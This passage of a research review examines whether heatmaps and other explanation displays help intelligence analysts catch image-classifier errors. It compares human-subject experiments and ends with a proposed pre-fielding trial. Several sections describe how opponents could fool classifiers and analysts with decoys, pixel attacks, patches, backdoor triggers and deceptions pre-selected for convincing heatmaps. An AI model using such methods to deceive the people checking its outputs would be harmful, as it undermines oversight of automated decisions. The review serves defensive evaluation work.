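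| Wrong labels accepted on attacked photographs | Dogs | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 32% | 29% |
| Grad-CAM | 35% | 30% |
| Extremal perturbation | 41% | 25% |
| Prominent-object map | 33% | 28% |
| Similar photographs | 42% | 25% |

On attacked dog images, people accepted wrong labels about ten percentage points more often with extremal perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. Each rate comes from roughly 300 to 350 decisions, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but it could easily explain the four-point gap for Grad-CAM. The claim that heatmaps impaired performance on these images is therefore well supported for extremal perturbation but uncertain for Grad-CAM.

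The examples in the appendix suggest why the explanations persuaded people. The attack made the classifier label a collie a "Shetland sheepdog", and both heatmap methods highlighted the dog's face, a sensible place to look for either breed. The similar photographs showed real Shetland sheepdogs, which look very much like collies.

The machine-learning researchers did about as well as the lay participants, although they judged only photographs of everyday objects. They accepted 14 of 46 wrong labels on attacked photographs when shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, and 17 of 64 when shown similar photographs.

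The attacked dog photographs were easier to judge than those the classifier had mislabelled by itself. With only the confidence score, people accepted 58% of the classifier's own wrong labels but 32% of those caused by the attack. The two sets contained different photographs, so the comparison is rough. Still, the attack was designed to deceive only the classifier, and people could often reject the labels it produced.

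### People predicting errors on misleading photographs

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report a more encouraging result, but they used unaltered photographs that people find easy and classifiers tend to get confidently wrong. In one case, the classifier labelled an accordion "breastplate".

The 160 participants had to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each photograph. When the classifier was wrong, the choices were its wrong label and the true one. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, a quarter saw heatmaps, a quarter saw example photographs, and the rest saw both. The coefficients of the published statistical model imply these rates for a typical participant and category:

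| Correct predictions of the classifier's label | No explanation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading photographs, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% |
| Ordinary photographs, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% |
| Ordinary photographs, classifier right | 97% | 95% |

Heatmaps nearly doubled the share of errors that people predicted on the misleading photographs, but slightly reduced the share of correct classifications they predicted. Examples helped less, and adding them to heatmaps brought no further gain. If predicting that the classifier was right counts as acceptance, heatmaps made people less inclined to accept, but also raised d′, a measure of how well they told correct classifications from errors, from about 1.3 to 1.6. The improvement therefore came from more than general suspicion, unlike in the earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, where d′ hardly changed.

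As in that experiment, the net benefit depends on how often the classifier errs. If one photograph in ten were misleading and the rest were ordinary ones that the classifier gets right, the gains and losses would almost exactly cancel.

Folke and colleagues found that heatmaps helped more with misleading photographs than with ordinary errors, and suggest that the classifier relies on strange features more often in misleading photographs. That difference may not be reliable, since Yang and colleagues saw no clear distinction between the two kinds of error in pilot work for *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* and decided to treat them as one.

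The conflict with the dog experiment comes largely from the difference in tasks. Folke and colleagues set an AI-focused task, in which a heatmap over an odd part of the accordion was useful evidence. The people judging dogs had to identify the breed, and a heatmap over the face gave them very little information about it.

The tasks also differed in how familiar the subjects were, since most people know accordions better than dog breeds. Heatmaps did no clear harm on attacked photographs of everyday objects either. To separate the effect of the task from that of familiarity, an experimenter would have to give people both tasks with the same attacked photographs. An analyst given a blurred image of a vehicle and a label is in much the same position as the people judging dogs.

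### Errors that an opponent can choose

When a classifier errs by chance, some of its heatmaps highlight the vehicle and others highlight a hedge, so an analyst who rejects labels with odd maps will catch a few of the errors. An opponent who makes deceptive images can discard those that produce odd maps and use only those with convincing maps.

Suppose 30% of attempts to disguise a truck as a tank produce both the wrong label and a convincing map. An opponent who tests ten independent attempts in advance has a 97% chance of finding at least one that does both, and can then show the analyst only a successful one.

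To test an attack in advance, an opponent needs a classifier that behaves like the analyst's. The fog experiment shows that attacks designed on one set of networks often change the labels of others, but it did not measure whether the maps from those other networks are also convincing. An opponent who has to paint a real vehicle has far less control than one who can edit a file, and cannot be sure of the angle, light and resolution of the next satellite image.

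A good decoy doesn't need such testing. The better it imitates a tank, the more closely its heatmap should resemble a real tank's. If an agency measured how often analysts accept wrong labels using only its classifier's accidental errors, it could underestimate how often they would accept wrong labels that an opponent had planned.

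## Interface designs and training that reduce acceptance of errors

A label and a heatmap alone give an analyst little protection against an opponent who chooses errors with convincing heatmaps. In experiments, three other designs have made people less likely to accept wrong outputs: steps that make people think before they follow advice, known examples with the matching parts marked, and examples of rival labels. For displays that show two answers, questions split into parts, uncertainty displays and interactive explanations, the evidence mostly shows higher average accuracy or user satisfaction, neither of which establishes that people accept fewer errors.

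### Thinking before the advice appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, any step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

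Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer first and then revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
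| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The drop from 64% to 48% was statistically significant, but the drop from 30% to 26% for the full decision, which included the substitute, was not. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, so people must have made slightly worse use of the AI when it was right. The published averages imply that on those meals they chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without any AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

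The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording one's own answer first works best. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists without heatmaps answered first but still gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about a third of the time.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy demanding thought, according to a short questionnaire, gained most from these designs but trusted them less than the ordinary ones. Their rate of following wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. For the other participants it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Analysts with two hundred boxes to check might type "vehicle" each time just to reveal the label. Giving them some choice could make the extra work more tolerable, since people in Hood's text experiment were about twice as likely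 to finish when they could choose the format.

If analysts write down what they see in an image before the classifier's label appears, pixel changes and backdoors that affect only the classifier should not alter that first reading. If the program also hides its bounding boxes at first, analysts have to search the whole image and may find a vehicle that the program missed. Recording a reading first does not protect against a good decoy, which deceives the analyst as well as the classifier. An analyst who has already written "tank" will then take the classifier's matching label as independent confirmation.

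### Matching parts of known examples

In the earlier experiment on dog breeds, showing people similar photographs from the predicted class made them accept more wrong labels. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) added marks showing which parts of the photographs match.

The classifier first finds the 50 training photographs most like the new one. It divides the new photograph into 49 patches, looks for a match for each patch in each of those 50 photographs, and scores each photograph on its five best matches. It then chooses the most common label among the 20 highest-scoring photographs. The user sees up to five photographs with that label, with boxes marking the matching patches, such as a beak in each picture.

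About 60 lay participants per design judged labels for bird photographs, and half of the labels were wrong. The d′ and c values below are approximate because they are calculated from average acceptance rates.

| Bird photographs | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | 58.8% | 89.9% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| With similar photographs | 66.8% | 96.3% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
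| With matching parts marked | 46.6% | 86.0% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

People who saw matching parts were stricter than those who saw only the label, and perhaps slightly better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Similar photographs without marks gave the highest d′, but made people so lenient that they accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. The three rows come from different classifiers, which make different mistakes, so small differences in d′ mean little.

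A cleaner comparison kept the classifier and photographs the same but hid the boxes from one group. Overall accuracy was significantly higher with the boxes (69.7%) than without them (65.7%). This fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, because the boxes make it quicker to check one beak against another.

The boxes made no significant difference for everyday objects. People who saw only a label and confidence score were the most accurate group, at 81.6%, compared with 77.2% for those who also saw matching parts, though the groups again used different classifiers. The design may therefore suit classes that are easy to confuse, such as tanks and trucks, but only if the image is sharp enough to show parts, and a tank 16 pixels long shows very few.

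Nguyen and colleagues also tested the classifiers, without human participants, on photographs altered to fool them. When a digitally added patch was designed to make the classifiers label every photograph a "toaster", the classifier that matches parts was right on 59.9% of them and an ordinary ResNet-50 on 55.0%. With small pixel changes, the figures were 8.1% and 5.9%. The design hardly protects the classifier, so any protection has to come from the person reading the display. If the object were a decoy, the display would show its false turret beside a real one, which could expose a crude copy but would make a good one more convincing.

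### Examples of rival labels

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed which examples people saw instead of marking them. One group of 33 lay participants saw five photographs of the predicted bird species. Another group of 27 saw one photograph from each of the five most likely species. The first group accepted 77.7% of wrong labels and 91.0% of correct ones, while the second accepted 50.7% and 79.8%. In signal detection terms, the second group was much stricter about accepting labels (c = −0.43, compared with −1.05) and somewhat better at telling wrong labels from correct ones (d′ = 0.82, compared with 0.58).

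The comparison favors the new display because the alternative, five photographs of the predicted species, is a format known to encourage acceptance. No group saw the label alone.

Half of the labels in both bird experiments were wrong. If people kept the same acceptance rates with a classifier that gets 100 labels in 1,000 wrong, most of the additional labels they rejected out of caution would be correct.

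| Change per 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong | Extra wrong labels rejected | Extra correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Matching parts, compared with the label alone | 12 | 35 |
| Rival species, compared with the predicted species | 27 | 101 |

Showing matching parts would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 24% of the classifier's labels were wrong, and showing rival species only if more than about 29% were. Below those error rates, an agency might still accept the lower accuracy if a rejected label merely goes to a second analyst while an accepted false label goes into a report.

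Software can also make the comparison itself. *PCNN* trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species, and used its scores to rerank the classifier's ten most likely labels. This raised the accuracy of a strong bird classifier from 85.8% to 88.6% and that of a weaker one from 63.0% to 74.5%, which leaves fewer errors for an analyst to catch. Processing took about seven times as long.

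If an opponent disguises a truck as a tank, "truck" may still be among the most likely labels, in which case the analyst will see an image of a real truck for comparison. An opponent who can test the classifier might push "truck" off the list. The right label for an inflatable tank is "decoy", which can appear only if the classifier has learned that class.

### Two answers, or several smaller questions

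A simpler way to present a competing answer is to show the model's two most likely answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using text questions, lay participants and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, people answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short reasons. The model alone scored 37.7%.

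Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Xu and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as overreliance. But people did not do worse on the questions the model got wrong, so average accuracy rose with no clear change in the acceptance of errors.

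In the team's other design, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed the ones it was unsure of to people, and combined all the answers. The asymmetry disappeared. Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because participants worked without seeing the model's answers. But they describe a method in which participants saw the model's proposed answer to every smaller question, so the cause remains unclear.

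The benefit also varied widely. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 41.7 points on hard science questions, although each dataset contributed only about 15 questions on average. Accuracy did not change on three datasets that required people to detect deception. For these, the model had divided up the surface content, for example by turning a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, but none of its questions addressed whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

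A classifier's developers could make the same mistake with vehicles if they wrote a checklist that covered only the hull, turret and barrel, because an inflatable tank would pass it. The checklist would also have to include whether the vehicle has left tracks or moved since the last image.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar images

Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels with a score of 80% are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, so some developers replace the score with a conformal prediction set, a list of labels long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

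To build the sets, a developer takes labelled images that the classifier has not seen. For each one, the software adds up the class probabilities from the highest downwards until it reaches the correct class, and records the total. For 95% coverage, it picks a threshold that about 95% of these totals do not exceed. For a new image, it lists labels from the top until their probabilities reach that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the classifier gives 55% to "tank", 30% to "truck" and 9% to "self-propelled gun". The first two add up to only 85%, so the set contains all three. The guarantee is

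P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the image, Y its correct label, C(X) the set and α the permitted error rate, here 5%. It holds on average, and only for images of the same kind as those used to set the threshold.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, 12 of which had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no prediction, the most likely label, the ten most likely labels, or a prediction set. They were less accurate with the sets than with the ranked labels on ordinary photographs, but more accurate with the sets on degraded ones, where the sets were longer and still usually contained the right label. Participants were willing to pay about the same for each display, so their preferences did not reflect which display helped with which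 kind of photograph.

The experiment measured how often people chose the right label, not how often they accepted a wrong one. It also did not test an explicit warning that an image is unlike the training data. An analyst shown a set of forty labels has to infer that warning from the size of the set.

Evidence on plain confidence scores is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more appropriately, while visual explanations made no significant difference. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to an explanation did not significantly change any result.

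Deception is likely to weaken all of these displays, because an opponent's images are not a random sample of ordinary ones. On the deception questions used by Xu and colleagues, the language model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Fog or a crude pattern might lengthen a prediction set, but a good decoy should produce a short, confident one because it looks like the tanks in the training data.

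### Interactive explanations

In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people tried mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. A slider hid the less important parts of an explanation. Pointing at a heatmap showed the name of the nearest body part. Menus changed the bird's features, such as wing colour, and showed whether the prediction changed. Participants preferred the named parts to a fixed explanation, and half found the menus overwhelming. The study collected ratings, preferences and interviews, so it is evidence only of satisfaction.

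In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) had 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, make 1,400 judgements of bird labels with the matching-parts display. In some sessions, participants could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see its new answer. They accepted 40.6% of wrong labels with this control and 39.9% without it. They accepted 86.8% of correct labels with it and 85.2% without it.

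Being able to interact with the classifier mattered less than how it responded. Participants rejected a wrong label 65.4% of the time when the classifier then switched to the right one, but only 52.6% of the time when it repeated its mistake, perhaps because they took the repetition as confirmation. If an analyst excluded a painted pattern from the classifier's view, the label might change and expose the trick. But every part of a decoy supports "tank", so the label would persist and falsely reassure the analyst.

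### Training analysts to recognise generated photographs

The best evidence on working analysts comes from a study of training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 32 analysts employed by the US government made 2,544 judgements about whether photographs of people were real or AI-generated. They worked without a classifier, so they saw no labels, heatmaps or other explanations.

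Each analyst judged about 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote lesson, and judged about 40 more. One group saw image set A before the lesson and set B after, and the other saw them in the reverse order. The lesson used 50 generated and seven real images to teach five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, artificial textures, objects that could not work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no social or historical sense. Analysts were also taught to look for things generators do badly and not to rely on a single clue.

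The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from a baseline of 72%. Most of the reported gain was on real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, compared with a non-significant 4 points on generated ones. The gain on real images would be a welcome contrast with an earlier course that, according to Kamali and colleagues, improved detection of generated faces by nearly 20 points but made people 5 points less accurate on real ones.

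However, the paper's own coefficients point to a smaller gain with a different source. The 9-point figure is the change in one group minus the change in the other. Both groups attended the lesson, so any benefit they shared cancels out, and what remains mainly reflects which image set was easier. Comparing untrained and trained analysts on the same images avoids the problem. The coefficients imply these approximate accuracies:

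| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All images, set A | 72% | 78% |
| All images, set B | 68% | 73% |
| Real images, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real images, set B | 61% | 63% |
| Generated images, set A | 78% | 87% |
| Generated images, set B | 77% | 84% |

By this calculation, training raised accuracy by five or six points overall, about eight on generated images and three on real ones. Two other results in the paper are consistent with this estimate. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more gained 2.0, an average of about 5.5. In the signal detection analysis, which averages over the two orders, d′ increased by 0.36 (p = 0.003), with a small, non-significant shift towards calling images generated. The training therefore helped analysts tell generated images from real ones, rather than just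 making them suspicious of everything, but the claim that it worked mainly by improving accuracy on real images is doubtful.

Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts right after the training, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. The flaws they taught came from generators available in 2024, and newer generators may not produce them. An opponent can also discard any image with a visible flaw. Much of the training would not transfer to satellite images, which show no hands or faces.

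The form of training also matters. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared written tips, visual demonstrations, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how deepfakes are generated. Kamali and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for teaching people by pointing out flaws in example images.

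*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that intelligence analysts need basic training in AI, but not the skills to build the tools. A course on a vehicle classifier could show analysts wrong labels that the classifier assigned with high confidence, along with the heatmap for each. The two-set design would suit a test of this course, which would compare how often each group accepts wrong labels on the same images before and after training.

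## Whether explanation features suit intelligence imagery tools

An agency that buys a vehicle classifier has to decide whether to show its analysts heatmaps. The usual argument for showing them is that analysts must justify their judgements. A US defence agency made this argument in 2016, before most of the experiments on heatmaps.

### DARPA's intelligence analyst

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), uses an intelligence analyst as its first example of a user. The analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm and needs to know why it flagged a certain activity. DARPA noted that such algorithms often raise false alarms, which the analyst must weed out, and that their performance can drift over time. It predicted that effective explanations "would greatly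 help with all of these tasks".

Accountability was part of the motive. David Gunning, who managed the programme, told The Washington Times (2018) that analysts have to put their names on recommendations without always understanding what prompted them.

DARPA planned to compare the new systems with existing classifiers that had a basic interface. Both the classifier and the display would have differed, so the comparison could not have isolated the effect of an explanation.

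Turek's 2021 DARPA presentation, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, reports that the programme's studies eventually involved about 12,700 people. Its main findings include that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them can hinder performance. The first finding seems to confirm DARPA's prediction, but the presentation pools very different tasks and gives no acceptance rates. In Müller's review, heatmaps helped with wrong outputs mainly in AI-focused tasks.

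One of DARPA's own examples shows why the task matters. Radiologists saw example images chosen to explain an algorithm that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had one.

### What the US rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for US intelligence agencies. Its analytic standards grew out of a 2004 law that drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction (McMahon, 2024). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), since amended, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception. They must also explain their uncertainty, assess plausible alternatives and support each judgement with evidence and reasoning.

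A heatmap adds little to most parts of an intelligence assessment. An analyst can justify calling a vehicle a tank by noting that it has a turret and a long barrel. That the classifier relied on the front of the hull is a fact about how the program reached its answer, and it belongs at most in the account of methods. Examples of other labels the vehicle might have been given are closer to an assessment of alternatives.

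ODNI reserves "very likely" for a probability of 80% to 95%. Reporting a classifier's confidence score of "tank, 91%" as "very likely a tank" is therefore justified only if its scores are calibrated for similar images. ODNI also uses "confidence" for how firmly the evidence supports a judgement, which a classifier's confidence score does not measure.

A second directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes staff responsible for any analysis based on AI. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace the AI's findings. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the analytic standards. ODNI does not require heatmaps or any other particular explanation. If a classifier labels a truck "tank", an analyst who has the photograph can challenge the label by pointing to the truck's rear wheels, even without knowing the basis for the label.

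ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included both directives in April 2026. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded a 2024 memorandum that ODNI had based parts of the AI directive on. The new memorandum requires agencies to update their policies, so the AI directive's details may change. It also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days. Those deadlines fell in September and October 2026.

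The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary, but does not mention explanations. The testing it describes covers properties of the system, such as reliability and security. A classifier could pass such tests even if its heatmaps made analysts accept more of its errors.

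These documents contain very little about what imagery analysts currently see on their screens. ODNI requires a notice, such as a watermark, on data that AI has produced or substantially influenced, with exceptions for security. It also requires a registry of AI models for intelligence staff, not the public. According to Federal News Network, ODNI has standardised how analysts cite commercial information, including services that use AI. None of this shows whether a particular tool displays heatmaps, example images or only a score.

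### The break-even error rate

If the rules leave the choice open, an agency can decide by weighing the extra correct labels that analysts accept against the extra wrong ones. Let e be the share of the classifier's labels that are wrong. Suppose that an explanation raises the correct-acceptance rate by g and the wrong-acceptance rate by h. Each extra acceptance of a correct label adds a right decision, and each extra acceptance of a wrong label removes one, so accuracy changes by

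(1 − e)g − eh

This is positive only while

e < g / (g + h)

In the invented example, heatmap A raised acceptance of correct labels by 8 percentage points and acceptance of wrong labels by 14. Its break-even error rate is therefore 8/22, or about 36%, well above the example's error rate of 20%.

The same formula applies to the unaltered photographs in the 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, with the confidence score alone as the baseline.

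| | Rise in correct acceptance (g) | Rise in wrong acceptance (h) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation, dogs | 3.9 points | 9.2 points | 30% |
| Similar photographs, dogs | 4.5 points | 8.7 points | 34% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 3.5 points | 1.4 points | 71% |

The last figure is especially uncertain because chance could easily produce rises that small. The formula also assumes that people accept both correct and wrong labels more often. An explanation that leads them to accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones helps at any error rate, while one that makes them stricter about all labels, as rival examples did, helps only when the error rate is above its break-even point.

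Accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong label costs r times as much as rejecting a correct one, the condition becomes

e < g / (g + rh)

With heatmap A, the break-even rate falls from 36% to about 10% when r is 5, and to about 5% when r is 10. The ratio could be much higher if a false "tank" label leads to a strike on a truck. But it could be below 1 if the analyst's job is to warn of an invasion, because rejecting the label on a real tank may then be the worse mistake. When r is one fifth, the break-even rate rises to 74%.

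### How deception changes the calculation

Suppose 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong by accident, before deception adds more wrong labels. Heatmap A leads analysts to accept 76 more of the 950 correct labels and 7 more of the 50 wrong ones. The heatmap is worth having as long as accepting a wrong label does less than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Suppose an opponent's decoys and disguises account for 100 of the 1,000 labels, all of them wrong, and 5% of the other 900 are wrong by accident. Heatmaps then lead analysts to accept about 68 more correct labels and 20 more wrong ones. The break-even ratio of the harm from accepting a wrong label to the benefit of accepting a correct one falls to about 3.4. If the opponent also selects deceptions with convincing heatmaps, the heatmaps might raise acceptance of those 100 labels by 24 percentage points instead of 14, and the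 ratio would fall to about 2.3.

The rise from 14 to 24 is an assumption. In the dog experiment, extremal perturbation raised wrong acceptance by about nine points both for the classifier's own errors and for attacked photographs, so attacks did not increase h there. However, the researchers did not select attacks for how convincing their maps were, which an opponent could do.

### Rare targets

Analysts need to know the error rate for the label on the screen, which can be far higher than the classifier's overall error rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the launchers and mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for launchers. It is right about 95% of the time overall, but 495 of its 585 "launcher" labels, or about 85%, are wrong.

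For these labels, heatmap A would lead analysts to accept about 7 more real launchers and 69 more false ones. That is worthwhile only if rejecting a real launcher is at least about ten times as harmful as accepting a false one. An average over all vehicles would hide the problem because the other 9,415 labels are almost always right.

People tend to give too little weight to how rare something is, a bias called base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports how this bias interacts with a classifier that overuses a rare label. In the experiment, 46 British adults read lists of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. They had learned that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer.

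Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected the cases so that each model was right on exactly half, although on the full test set the first model was 81.9% accurate and the second 73.2%.

| Average over participants | Balanced model | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
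| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Participants working with the skewed model resisted more of its wrong advice but also ignored most of its correct advice. Some of these rejections may have been sensible, because the model mostly suggested dengue and participants knew that dengue was rare.

Despite this resistance, the skewed model's advice made participants more likely to choose dengue. Over successive cases, they also chose it more often before seeing the advice. The analysis of this trend was not preregistered, so it needs confirmation. If the trend holds for imagery, an analyst who writes down a first reading before seeing the label may still be influenced by hundreds of earlier labels.

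Developers may add images of launchers to a training set because real examples are scarce, and the classifier may then overuse that label. A heatmap would not reveal this, because it shows where the evidence lies in one image, not how often the classifier uses a label. The disease experiment used no images or explanations, so it does not show whether a heatmap would reduce or worsen the bias. A display could instead state how many of the last 100 "launcher" labels proved correct, if the agency knows.

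### The tester with many images

A tester who examines a classifier before delivery can look for patterns across hundreds of heatmaps. One map that highlights tracks in the mud may be an accident, but if 60 out of 200 do, the classifier has probably learned to rely on them. The tester can check by comparing its accuracy on tanks with and without tracks around them.

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) built faults into classifiers to test which faults explanations would expose. Heatmaps could reveal that a classifier relied on the background of an image, but they did not reliably reveal that some of its training images had wrong labels.

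In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the tester does not know what fault to look for. They found that heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially for faults that are hard to see, such as reliance on a blurred background. Some heatmaps also made a classifier appear to rely on a false clue when it did not. A tester who already suspects that the classifier relies on the tracks in the mud is therefore in a much better position than one who only suspects that something is wrong.

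Balayn and colleagues (2022) had somewhat better results with 18 machine-learning practitioners, who explored a classifier through an interface that offered several kinds of explanation. Two thirds of them identified faults. They combined visual and written explanations and moved between them in different orders, so the result supports using several kinds of explanation together, not heatmaps alone. Müller cites the study as evidence that people can misinterpret how relevant a highlighted feature is.

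Testers may also be able to find a backdoor. Turek describes a tool that lets users create altered images, look for possible triggers and test them. In September 2020, a person using it did better than the automated detection systems of the time. The tool let people test their suspicions, which an analyst with one satellite photograph and a fixed heatmap cannot do.

### The reviewer of a past judgement

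Turek includes after-action reviews among the uses of explanations. In such a review, someone might ask, months later, why an analyst reported a tank that turned out to be a truck. ODNI also requires agencies to be able to audit their AI.

A saved heatmap gives a reviewer a useful record of what the analyst saw, even if it explains the classifier poorly. Recomputing it later may give a different map if the vendor has updated the classifier. The reviewer also needs the image, the label, the scores for other labels and the analyst's first reading. The first reading helps show whether the analyst relied on the classifier or agreed with it by coincidence.

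Reviewers also know how the case ended, so a map with some colour on the tree line may look to them like an obvious warning, even though the analyst had seen dozens of similar maps with correct labels. A fair review would compare the map with maps from ordinary cases. The studies of doctors, sonar operators and lay participants all tested people making a decision, so they offer no direct evidence about reviewers.

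### Keep, hide or remove

The best experimental argument for keeping heatmaps in analysts' tools is the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed about half as many wrong recommendations when they had heatmaps. A heatmap can also direct an analyst to an easily overlooked gun barrel. However, the researchers had altered those recommendations, and a heatmap is much less likely to conflict with a mistake the classifier makes on its own.

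Hiding heatmaps by default would let analysts judge the photograph first and open the map only if they had a question about the classifier. Testers and reviewers would keep full access. But analysts would probably open the map when they were unsure, and in the text experiment by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, highlights gave people no protection on the most difficult cases. In the baggage experiment, showing explanations only on request had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the detector. Hiding the map may save time without making analysts more careful when they open it.

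One reason to remove heatmaps from analysts' screens is that the sonar operators worked more slowly with them and classified no better. Another is that an opponent can exploit a map that analysts find reassuring. A third is that software can sometimes use the information in place of an analyst. Turek describes Guided Zoom, a technique that compares the evidence behind a classifier's answer with the evidence the classifier learned from in training and can then correct the answer. It raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5% to 88.9%, and nobody had to interpret a map.

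But removing the map leaves the label, and people in the dog experiment who saw only a label and a score still accepted 58% of the classifier's wrong labels. Analysts would also lose the occasional useful warning that a classifier is relying on a hedge or a shadow. Until an agency has tested its own tool, hiding the map by default is the more cautious choice because it keeps that warning available and is easy to reverse. The evidence for this preference is weak, and a good trial could overturn it.

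### A trial before fielding

The trial should use working analysts, the agency's own classifier and the display it intends to field. Suppose 60 analysts each judge 200 labelled vehicles over several sessions. Of the labels, 160 are correct, 20 are the classifier's own mistakes and 20 result from planted deceptions. Each analyst sees half the images of each kind with a heatmap and half without, and every image appears with a heatmap for half the analysts. Mixing images with and without heatmaps in every session avoids the main weakness of the mammography experiment, where the heatmaps always came last.

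A separate team should plan the deceptions. It could photograph real decoys and disguised vehicles, test them on a similar classifier and keep those with the most convincing saliency maps. It should also include some unselected deceptions, to measure whether selection raises h. The White House has asked for plans for a national security AI test range, which might suit this work if Congress funds it. The organisers also need ground records of what every vehicle was.

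Some real vehicles should have no box, so the trial also measures whether analysts find what the program missed. Analysts should record a first reading on only a separate set of images, because doing so on every image would change the behaviour under study. The organisers should also measure time per image, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify a long delay.

With these numbers, analysts would make 600 decisions on accidental errors, 600 on deceptions and 4,800 on correct labels with each display. If they accept about 40% of wrong labels, the margin of error on the heatmap's effect would be roughly 5.5 percentage points for each kind of error. For correct labels, it would be about 1.6 points at an acceptance rate of 80%. The true margins would be somewhat wider because the decisions are not fully independent.

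One label in five would be wrong in this trial, which may make analysts more suspicious than they are at work. A second phase could mix a few planted images into the daily workload for several months, with a safeguard to remove them before they reach a report. It would produce far fewer decisions on wrong labels, but it would show whether the effect persists when errors are rare and analysts are busy.

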